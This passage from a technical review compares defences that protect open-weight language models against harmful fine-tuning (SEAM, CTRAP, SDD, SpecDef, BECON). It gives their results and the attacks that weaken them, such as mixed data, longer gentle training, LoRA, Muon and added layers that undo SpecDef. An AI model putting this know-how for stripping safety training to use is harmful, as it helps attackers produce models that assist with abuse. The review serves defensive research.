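To make the cosine more negative, SEAM has to account for how the two gradients change as the weights move. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a loss, describes this change. For a model with 7 billion weights, the matrix would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

SEAM needs only the product of each Hessian with one particular vector. Let $\hat g_h$ and $\hat g_b$ be the gradients scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be their cosine similarity. Then

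$$\nabla c=\frac{H_h\delta_h}{\|g_h\|}+\frac{H_b\delta_b}{\|g_b\|},\qquad \delta_h=\hat g_b-c\,\hat g_h,\qquad \delta_b=\hat g_h-c\,\hat g_b,$$

where $H_h$ and $H_b$ are the Hessians of the harmful and benign losses. The vector $\delta_h$ is the part of the benign direction that is perpendicular to the harmful gradient. If the gradients are already exactly opposite, both $\delta$ vectors are zero and this term leaves the weights alone.

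SEAM estimates each product by moving the weights slightly and computing the gradient again:

$$H_h\delta_h\approx\frac{g_h(\theta+\epsilon\delta_h)-g_h(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

This estimate can be accurate. For example, if a model has one weight, $x$, and its gradient is $x^3$, the gradient's true rate of change at $x=1$ is 3. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the estimate is $(1.001^3-1)/0.001$, or about 3.003.

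For the whole cosine term, Wang and colleagues prove that the error is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{L_h}{\|g_h\|}+\frac{L_b}{\|g_b\|}\right)+O(\epsilon^2),$$

where $L_h$ and $L_b$ limit how quickly the Hessians themselves change nearby. A smaller $\epsilon$ reduces this error until rounding errors in the computer take over. The estimate is also less reliable when either gradient is small. In their experiments $\epsilon=0.001$ worked well, while a value of $10^{-6}$, or of 0.01 and above, either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the self-destructive effect. With the cosine term, training took about three times as long as without it.

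### What happens to SEAM under attack

Wang and colleagues ran the same attacks on the SEAM version of Llama-2-7b as on the undefended model, again with 20 random seeds. The table gives the averages:

| Learning rate | Harmfulness (%) | Capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.0 | 26.6 |

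At the highest rate, the undefended model reached a harmfulness of 79.5% and kept a capability of 50.2%. The SEAM model's capability was 26.6%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Standard deviations across seeds were at most 1.4 percentage points.

SEAM seems to protect the model in two ways. Up to a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, it behaves mainly like an anchoring defence. The sample answers at $5\times10^{-5}$ are fluent refusals, and the model keeps much of its capability. At $10^{-4}$, the samples are strings of common words such as "to the you a", so a harmfulness of zero at this rate means that the model can no longer write coherently, not that it still refuses.

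Some of the best evidence for the trainability explanation comes from varying $\beta$, the weight on the cosine term. When Wang and colleagues reduced $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001, the model still resisted the attack at $5\times10^{-5}$, with a harmfulness of 3.3% and a capability of 48.7%. At $10^{-4}$, harmfulness rose to 67.5%, while capability was still 47.3%. With the link between the gradients almost removed, SEAM failed in the same way as the earlier defences. At every larger $\beta$ tested, from 0.001 to 1, the model collapsed under the stronger attack and its harmfulness was at most 1.5%.

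The attack did less damage to the model's capability without the term that raises the harmful loss. Without the refusal loss, the model performed close to chance even before the attack.

An attacker might hope to avoid the collapse by training gently for longer. Wang and colleagues tested this at much lower learning rates:

| Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | Harmfulness (%) | Capability (%) |
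|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 6.3 | 45.5 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 2,500 | 0.0125 | 9.7 | 40.5 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 12,500 | 0.0125 | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 50,000 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 12,500 | 0.0625 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 50,000 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The product of learning rate and steps predicts the outcome quite well. The two attacks with a product of 0.0125 had almost the same result, although one ran for five times as many steps. The main experiment also fits, since the model survived a product of 0.02 and collapsed at 0.025. A lower learning rate therefore seems to delay the collapse without preventing it. But the results cover only the end of each run, so they don't show how harmful the model became during training.

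### Attacks designed with SEAM in mind

Wang and colleagues also ran several tests that simulate an attacker who knows about the defence. Adding random noise to the harmful gradients made almost no difference. When they tried to undo the opposition between the gradients during the attack, the model still collapsed at learning rates of $8\times10^{-5}$ and above.

Other attacks left more of the model's capability intact. When the researchers kept the middle layers fixed, capability at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ fell only to 37.3%, and harmfulness was 6.4%. The paper gives no usable comparison with an undefended model, because its figures for that model are identical to those from the main experiment, where no layers were fixed. In four attacks with LoRA, capability stayed between 43.6% and 48.6%, and harmfulness was at most 8.6%. The model therefore collapses mostly under strong full fine-tuning.

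Mixing harmful and harmless data is a relevant test because the harmless examples push the benign loss down again. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the SEAM model's harmfulness rose to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The paper describes a gradual loss of capability as the harmful share grows, but the capability it reports barely changes, from 50.9% before the attack to 50.8% after it. The defence therefore prevented most of the harm in this test without destroying the model. That makes sense if the harmful and benign gradients point in opposite directions and have similar lengths, since the harmless majority then determines the direction of training and pushes the harmful loss up.

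In a related test, the attacker trained on harmful data but added a penalty for losing performance on harmless data. SEAM's harmfulness rose from 3.1% without the penalty to 9.4% with the largest one, and capability rose from 42.7% to 44.6%. However, the harmfulness scores for the four penalties (5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.4) nearly match those for the four mixtures in the previous test (5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.5), which may be a copying error.

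Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed model by training it on 10,000 harmless examples, 10,000 harmful ones or an equal mix. Each run made 50 passes over the data, or 62,500 steps, compared with 250 in the attack that had destroyed the model. Capability rose from 24.5% to 25.8% at best. They tried only one learning rate, but the damage seems hard to reverse. This is of limited value as a defence, because an attacker can start again from the released weights.

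### CTRAP

CTRAP builds the collapse into a simulated attack. Yi and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\big).$$

The collapse loss is the average of $-\log p(e)$ over ordinary conversations, where $e$ is one fixed token. It is low when the model predicts $e$ regardless of context. CTRAP looks for weights at which the model works normally, but one harmful training step of size $\alpha$ moves it towards repeating $e$ endlessly. In the paper's examples, attacked models answer with a few normal words and then keep repeating "error".

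Like Booster, CTRAP is sensitive to the size of the simulated step, $\alpha$. After an attack with 100 harmful examples, the moderation model flagged 2.2% of the answers when $\alpha$ was 0.1, but 12.2% when it was 0.01 and 10.5% when it was 1.

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for fine-tuning services and attacked it at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with up to 500 harmful examples. On Llama-2-7B, a moderation model flagged 2.7% of answers after training on 300 examples, 12.8% after 400 and 30.7% after 500. With ordinary safety training, it flagged 36.4%, 44.0% and 52.6%. CTRAP still helped in the largest attack, but by less. It did better on Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B, where the moderation model flagged 11.3% and 1.6% of answers after 500 examples.

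The paper doesn't report general capability after these attacks, so the only evidence for collapse is sample answers and a plot of the collapse loss. The plot is confusing because, by the paper's formula, the collapse loss should fall as the model collapses, but Yi and colleagues describe it as rising.

### SDD

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs harmful requests with well-written answers to other questions. A request for help with bullying a child might get a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A separate model compares the meaning of each request and answer, and the researchers replace any answer that is too closely related. They then fine-tune on about 8,000 of these pairs in the ordinary way, without using a simulated attack or a gradient angle. A variant puts a refusal before the irrelevant answer.

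Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker has to make harmful answers more likely than the model's original ones. Since the original answers are good general text, making them less likely should damage the model's ability to write good text. But the attack only has to make an original answer, such as a biography, less likely as a reply to a harmful request, and this needn't make the model worse at writing biographies when someone asks for one. They also prove that harmful fine-tuning can reduce general performance under certain conditions, but they don't prove that SDD creates those conditions.

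In their experiments, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the SDD version of Llama-2-7b-chat gave no answers with the highest harmfulness rating, compared with 80% for the undefended model. The SDD model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning, but rose to 49.1% after harmless fine-tuning. There is no MMLU result for an undefended model after the same harmful fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from SDD and how much from the attack. In the 72 longer attacks described earlier, Llama-3.1 models defended with SDD or CTRAP ended up nearly as harmful as the undefended model.

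### Is it a no-win situation?

Wang and colleagues claim that SEAM puts attackers in a "no-win situation". Weak attacks fail to make the model harmful, and strong ones destroy it. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its capability exceeds 30%, and they report that none of the attacks in their main comparison achieved this. Three results elsewhere in the paper do:

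| Model and attack | SEAM harmfulness (%) | SEAM capability (%) | Undefended harmfulness (%) | Undefended capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, unseen categories, $2\times10^{-5}$ | 11.7 | 49.7 | 27.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, $5\times10^{-5}$ | 12.6 | 35.5 | 78.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3b, $10^{-4}$ | 17.5 | 40.4 | 77.4 | 50.0 |

To test unseen categories, the researchers trained SEAM on seven of BeaverTails' 14 categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. The weakest attack crossed both thresholds and left the model's capability almost intact. This contradicts the claim as stated, but the attack had limited success, since the harmfulness score was just above the threshold and less than half that of the undefended model. At $5\times10^{-5}$ the score was only 1.5%, so the higher score might partly be due to chance.

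The thresholds are debatable. A capability of 30% is barely above guessing, and few attackers would want such a model. The Llama-3.1-8b result is a weak success because the model lost most of its advantage over guessing. An attack with a harmfulness score just below 10% may still have achieved something, and several of the adaptive attacks ended there with most of the model's capability intact.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the dilemma is inescapable. SEAM makes the gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but both change as soon as training begins. Over $T$ small steps, the benign loss changes by approximately

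$$-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}g_h(\theta_t)\cdot g_b(\theta_t).$$

The damage continues only while the terms of this sum stay negative. Suppose the attack moves a single weight $x$ from 0 to 1, the harmful loss is $(1-x)^2$, and the benign loss exceeds its starting value by $0.4x(1-x)$. At release, the gradients have opposite signs, so their cosine is −1. The benign loss rises by 0.1 as $x$ reaches 0.5, then falls back to its starting value at $x=1$, where the harmful loss is zero.

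In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, the damage continued until the model collapsed, so Llama-2 doesn't seem to have such a hill along the path those attacks followed, though it may have one along other paths. The researchers didn't measure the angle between the gradients during an attack, and they leave attacks that preserve capability for future work.

The most serious evidence against the claim comes from outside the original team. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied several defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned each version on 1,000 examples. A tenth of these were harmful and the rest were sentences labelled by sentiment. A moderation model then judged the answers to new harmful requests:

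| Defence | Attack success rate after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.6 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 |
| SEAM | 73.4 |
| Booster | 71.8 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 |
| TAR | 50.4 |

In Kuo and colleagues' attack, SEAM reduced the success rate by only about 3 points. In Wang and colleagues' test, where a tenth of the data was harmful, the SEAM version of Llama-2-7b had scored 9.1% for harmfulness. Much of the gap may be due to the length of the attacks, since Kuo and colleagues made 20 passes over their data and Wang and colleagues made one.

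Their SEAM model also differed from the original. They trained it for 2,000 steps on a different set of harmful conversations, so the attack data came from a source not used to train the defence. They also may not have found the best settings. At release, the model scored 63.0% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

Kuo and colleagues don't report capability after fine-tuning, so their SEAM model may have collapsed. A classifier can rate a collapsed model as harmful. In one of Wang and colleagues' attacks, the SEAM version of Qwen2.5-3b scored 52.5% for harmfulness with a capability of 25.7%. But collapse seems unlikely in Kuo and colleagues' attack, because 90% of the training data was harmless, and mixed data did not reduce SEAM's capability in the original tests. If the model was still capable, 100 harmful examples and a low learning rate were enough to make it harmful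 without destroying it. Both research groups also bypassed SEAM without any fine-tuning, which a defence that depends on harmful training can't prevent.

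## Slowing the attack by increasing curvature

Self-destruction defences need harmful examples to train on, and they may protect less well against other kinds of examples. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (February 2026), Domenic Rosati, Xijie Zeng and colleagues propose a defence that needs none. SpecDef (spectral deformation) leaves the model's outputs, and therefore its harmful loss, unchanged, but raises the curvature so far that ordinary training breaks the model. The paper also proves a limit on how well this can work against an attacker who knows about the defence.

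### Three ways to slow training

Standard theory gives a number of steps that is enough for gradient descent to succeed. Let $\theta_*$ be the point that training approaches, and let $c_{\max}$ be the limit on curvature, as before. At the best learning rate, gradient descent finds a point where the gradient is no larger than $\epsilon$ within about

$$k=\frac{c_{\max}^2\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

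steps. If the loss is bowl-shaped, a faster method due to Yurii Nesterov brings it within $\epsilon$ of its minimum in about

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2\,c_{\max}\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}$$

steps. No method that uses only gradients has a better guarantee of this type.

A defender could therefore try to change where training ends up, how far away that point is, or the curvature. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues reject the first two, mainly because bad local minima are rare and easy to escape, and because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions. They also reject hiding the gradient behind random noise, since attackers have easily defeated such defences in other areas of machine learning.

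The remaining option is to increase curvature. Raising $c_{\max}$ a hundredfold multiplies the first step count by 10,000 and the second by 10. But both formulas give upper bounds on the number of steps needed, so training may finish much sooner. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes this objection to a similar bound, and argues that high curvature is necessary for slow training but doesn't guarantee it.

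### Why high curvature forces small steps

For the one-weight loss $\tfrac12cx^2$ described earlier, training is stable only if the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/c$, because a larger step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it. This limit is $2\times10^{-8}$ at a curvature $c$ of 100 million, but 200 at a curvature of 0.01. Flattening the harmful loss is therefore a poor defence, because it lets the attacker use larger learning rates.

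With only one weight, high curvature doesn't slow the attacker either. A learning rate of $1/c$ reaches the minimum in one step, whatever the value of $c$. The difficulty appears when a second weight has much lower curvature:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)=\tfrac12\left(10^6x^2+y^2\right).$$

The steep direction $x$ limits the learning rate to less than $2\times10^{-6}$. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, one step removes the whole error in $x$ but only a millionth of the error in $y$, so halving the error in $y$ takes about 693,000 steps. The condition number is the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest, here a million.

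Very small updates can also disappear through rounding. In the common 32-bit number format, a weight of 1 doesn't change if the update is smaller than about $3\times10^{-8}$. SpecDef is meant to make the attacker choose between learning rates too small to teach the model anything and rates large enough to break it.

### How SpecDef works

The basic trick works even in a model with one weight $w$, whose output is $w$. Suppose $w=1$ and the attacker wants an output of 2. With the loss $\tfrac12(w-2)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the output to 1.1.

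SpecDef multiplies the weight by a large number $\alpha$, say 1,000, and adds a second weight $c=1/\alpha=0.001$ after it. The output $cw$ is still 1. But the gradient with respect to $c$ is now

$$(cw-2)\,w=-1{,}000,$$

so the same learning rate moves $c$ from 0.001 to about 100, and the output jumps to about 100,000. The curvature in the direction of $c$ is $w^2$, or one million. An attacker could still succeed in one step with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. If the model also had to learn something through weights that SpecDef had left alone, though, this rate would be far too low for them.

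In a real model the weights form matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the amounts are its singular values. Any weight matrix can be written as $\theta=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the singular values and $U$ and $V$ contain the directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by $\alpha$ to get $\tilde\Sigma$, then inserts a new layer that shrinks the result again:

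$$\underbrace{U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top}_{\text{inserted layer}}\;\underbrace{U\tilde\Sigma V^\top}_{\text{enlarged layer}}=U\Sigma V^\top=\theta.$$

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues usually changed the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers. The calculation runs once, before release, and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b.

They also prove that a large singular value forces the curvature up. Parts of a deep network's Hessian have the form $ABC$, where $B$ is a weight matrix and $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the other layers. If $\sigma_1$ denotes the largest singular value and $H$ the Hessian, then

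$$\sigma_1(H)\ge q\,\sigma_1(B).$$

The factor $q$ is the product of one singular value of $A$, one singular value of $C$ and two cosines. The cosines measure how well the main directions of the three matrices line up. If either cosine is zero, the bound gives no information. In tests on small networks with $\sigma_1(B)=1{,}000$, the bound averaged 309 and the true value averaged 580.

### SpecDef against ordinary attacks

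Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested SpecDef with AdamW at the same five learning rates they had used to measure recovery times for earlier defences. Each run ended when the attack passed its target or the model diverged, meaning its perplexity had more than doubled. They counted divergence as a success for the defence.

On WMDP-Bio, SpecDef was applied to a Llama-3.1-8B model whose hazardous knowledge ELM had already suppressed. With a multiplier of 2,500 or more, every run diverged at every learning rate tested, and average accuracy ended between 17% and 31%.

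Harmful fine-tuning on BeaverTails needed a much larger multiplier. The table gives the average number of steps and the final harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Learning rate | Undefended | $\alpha=1{,}000$ | $\alpha=10{,}000$ | $\alpha=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 293 (0.62) | 33 (0.67) | 13 (0.62) | 10 (0.04) |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 96 (0.69) | 13 (0.60) | 10 (0.28) | 10 (0.02) |
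| $8\times10^{-6}$ | 76 (0.70) | 13 (0.61) | 10 (0.28) | 10 (0.04) |
| $10^{-5}$ | 63 (0.65) | 13 (0.62) | 10 (0.27) | 10 (0.03) |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 40 (0.75) | 10 (0.25) | 10 (0.16) | 10 (0.03) |

At a multiplier of one million, every run diverged and the models gave almost no harmful answers. At 1,000, SpecDef seems to have helped the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, the model became harmful in about 33 steps instead of 293, although at least one of the three runs also damaged the model enough to count as diverged.

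The one-weight model may explain this. Adam moves $c$ by about $\eta$ per step whatever the gradient's size, which changes the output by about $\alpha\eta$. A moderate $\alpha$ therefore speeds up learning, but a very large one makes each step overshoot. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues expected some acceleration with optimizers such as Adam, and intend SpecDef to be used only with multipliers large enough to make training diverge.

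Given this acceleration, the tests may also have needed lower learning rates. Many language models learn nothing below the lowest rate tested, but if SpecDef makes a given rate more powerful, a defended model may still learn below it. Most runs at high multipliers also ended at the first check, after ten steps, so they don't show whether the model would have recovered with more training. Qi, Wei and colleagues had found that some of TAR's early instability went away when the attack started more gently.

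The results were similar for larger models and for image generators. When the researchers attacked gpt-oss-20b with LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the undefended model took 580 steps to reach the target score. A multiplier of 1,000 cut this to 16 steps, and a multiplier of 10,000 made every run diverge. They also tested the image generator Stable Diffusion after removing its ability to produce nudity. LoRA training brought back 311 instances of nudity in a standard test without SpecDef and none with it, though a model that produces only broken images would also score zero.

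### Optimizers that take curvature into account

An optimizer that measures curvature could take short steps in directions of high curvature and longer ones elsewhere. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the WMDP-Bio attack with three such optimizers. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight separately and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon makes the update to each weight matrix roughly the same size in every direction.

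Sophia did worst, and all its runs diverged at a multiplier of 1,000. AdaHessian's runs all diverged at 10,000. Both estimate curvature one weight at a time, whereas SpecDef stretches directions that combine many weights, which may partly explain their poor results.

Muon was harder to stop than AdamW. At a multiplier of 1,000, none of its runs diverged, and at the highest of three learning rates it took 140 steps on average, compared with 316 on the undefended model. Some runs did not diverge even at 10,000, where every AdamW run in the same test had failed, but all of them diverged at 100,000. The defender can respond to a better optimizer by raising $\alpha$, which takes almost no extra work.

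### What SpecDef costs ordinary users

People who only run the model would notice little difference. Even with a multiplier of one billion, accuracy on MMLU and three other benchmarks changed by no more than a percentage point. But the inserted layers increased the size of the small language model SmolLM2-360M-Instruct from 360 million to 876 million parameters when every layer was protected.

People who want to fine-tune the model lose much more. SpecDef changes the weights without using any data, so it blocks harmless training as thoroughly as harmful training and completely fails the benign trainability condition. A developer could give trusted users a way to remove the defence, but if the model is open-weight, anyone who obtained that method could use it too.

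Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where somebody is. They see SpecDef as useful for safety, for example to prevent people from accidentally removing a model's refusals. Using it would make little sense for a model released for others to adapt.

### What an informed attacker has to pay

The paper's limit theorem concerns security. Suppose that a network has $n$ weight matrices and that the largest singular value among them is $M$. For any whole number $k$, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to at most

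$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding no more than $(k-1)n$ linear layers. The model still gives the same outputs. Its size grows roughly in proportion to $k$, while the largest singular value falls to its $k$-th root.

This is a bad trade for the defender. If training becomes stable once the largest singular value is down to $s$, the attacker needs

$$k\approx\frac{\log M}{\log s}.$$

With $s=10$, a defence that sets $M$ to one million requires $k=6$. Squaring $M$ to $10^{12}$ only doubles $k$ to 12, because $k$ depends on the logarithm of the defender's multiplier, just as the step count depended on the logarithm of the starting loss.

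Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured the cost on the fully protected SmolLM2 model. Without SpecDef, ten training steps were enough to remove its refusals and raise harmfulness above 70%. To attack the protected model, they had to increase its size by the following factors:

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | about 10 times |

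These factors are relative to the protected model's 876 million parameters, so the total increase over the original is more than twice as large. For the largest multiplier, the paper reports an enlarged model of 4.99 billion parameters. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The parameter count and memory use both grew by a factor of about 5.7, which fits the middle row better than the last one.

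The extra computation is trivial for a model this small, since 100 steps would take under 13 minutes, but it could matter more for a large model. If the same factors applied to a model with 70 billion parameters, SpecDef would roughly double its size, and a sixfold increase would then bring it to about 840 billion. Few amateurs could train a model that large, but the researchers expect that a government could.

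The theorem gives an amount of extra model that is enough for an attacker, but an attacker might need less. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues argue that less demanding attacks are unlikely to work, because simple rescaling or rounding of the weights makes the model unstable. But they acknowledge that SpecDef doesn't hide its compensating layers, and that an attacker who recognises them can undo the defence more directly.

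### How far the limit reaches

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that any open-weight defence that works by lengthening the time to convergence is vulnerable to this attack. They rely on another theorem, by which a defender can raise curvature without limit, while keeping the outputs the same, only through the weight matrices. The proof assumes a feed-forward network, inputs of limited size, and other components whose slopes and curvature are limited. The researchers say the result extends to transformers, the usual design for language models, under mild further assumptions.

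The two theorems make a strong case against defences like SpecDef. They apply less to defences that change the model's outputs, as TAR and RepNoise do, or that slow an attack by a modest factor instead of an unlimited one. To extend the conclusion to those defences, we need the earlier arguments against bad local minima, greater distance and flatter losses. Those arguments are reasonable but unproven, since they rest on how networks usually behave and on past failures.

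The theorem also covers only the largest singular value, and reducing it doesn't guarantee fast training, as the measurements on SmolLM2 illustrate. Moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together and can still make training unstable, which is why fewer added layers were enough when SpecDef had changed a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The claim that the attacker regains fast training therefore depends partly on these two experiments.

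The theorem doesn't cover SEAM either, but for a different reason. SEAM protects a model mainly by making harmful training damage its capability, so an attack can converge quickly and still leave the model useless. The paper calls for more work on defences that don't work by controlling convergence speed.

A later result by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues avoids some of these assumptions. Many different settings of the weights can give exactly the same outputs, and some train faster than others. A guarantee of slow recovery that depends only on properties shared by all these versions cannot require more steps than the fastest version needs. An attacker who can easily switch to a faster version will do so before training begins. For a model protected with SpecDef, the original model is one of the equivalent versions. A defence of this kind would be secure only if every version the attacker could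 reach were slow to train.

### Raising curvature only for harmful data

A defence would have to make training difficult only on harmful data to spare ordinary users. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest linking particular kinds of data to particular singular values. Only harmful text would then activate the stretched directions in a layer.

The one-weight model shows how clean this separation would have to be. If an input of size $x$ reaches the enlarged weight, the curvature in the direction of $c$ is $(\alpha x)^2$ when the original weight is 1. With $\alpha$ at one million, harmless text that activates the stretched direction only 1% as strongly as harmful text would still produce a curvature of 100 million. Requests for medical advice and requests for help with poisoning share much of their vocabulary and subject matter, so it seems unavoidable that both would activate the stretched direction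 to some extent. A smaller $\alpha$ would reduce the problem but also give less protection.

Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues pursue selective protection in *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (2026). Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say the guarantees in this line of work, which includes SpecDef, hold "under specified attack assumptions". They also say these methods preserve the model's outputs, so their argument about faster-training versions of a model applies here too. A guarantee against one specified attack wouldn't cover an attacker who first switches to such a version.

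*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, from November 2026, tries another selective approach. It builds on a 2025 proposal by Amber Yijia Zheng and colleagues to give the harmful loss a very high condition number, which they tested on linear models and image models. The new method, BECON, trains a language model on harmful examples with the objective

$$\mathcal{L}_s+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2\min_k\|g_k\|^2-\lambda_3\max_k\|g_k\|^2,$$

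where the $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term. The plateau term penalises how much one small simulated attack step lowers the harmful loss, as Booster does, and gives more weight to the examples that respond most. For the last two terms, BECON divides each harmful batch into parts and computes a gradient $g_k$ for each. The squared sizes of these gradients are a cheap stand-in for curvature. Shrinking the smallest and enlarging the largest should therefore raise the condition number.

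BECON largely preserved the model's ability to learn benign tasks. After fine-tuning on sentiment classification, the protected Llama-2-7B model scored 93.5%, compared with 93.9% for the unprotected one. The protected model did better on news topics (88.5% against 84.1%) but worse on school maths (16.0% against 18.2%). Before any fine-tuning, it scored about 4 points lower than the unprotected model on two of four general benchmarks.

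Its protection against harmful training was temporary. The researchers attacked the model with harmful data only, using LoRA and AdamW, and a moderation model judged the answers. The table gives the percentage it flagged as harmful:

| Learning rate | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 28.5 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
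| $10^{-4}$ | 55.8 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-4}$ | 54.1 | 52.4 | 54.8 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 54.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |

BECON was clearly the best of the three at the two lowest learning rates, but from $5\times10^{-4}$ upwards all three models were about equally harmful. Longer training also made BECON more harmful. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, its score rose from 1.0% after five passes through the data to 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. The researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Their theory predicts this, since its bounds allow the loss to fall further with more steps or a larger learning rate.

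Curvature also seems to account for only a small part of BECON's effect. In a simulated fine-tuning service where a fifth of the customer's data was harmful, ordinary safety training left 23.9% of answers harmful. Adding the two curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, and adding the plateau term alone reduced it to 10.4%. All three terms together reduced it to 3.7%, so the curvature terms helped mainly in combination with smaller harmful gradients.
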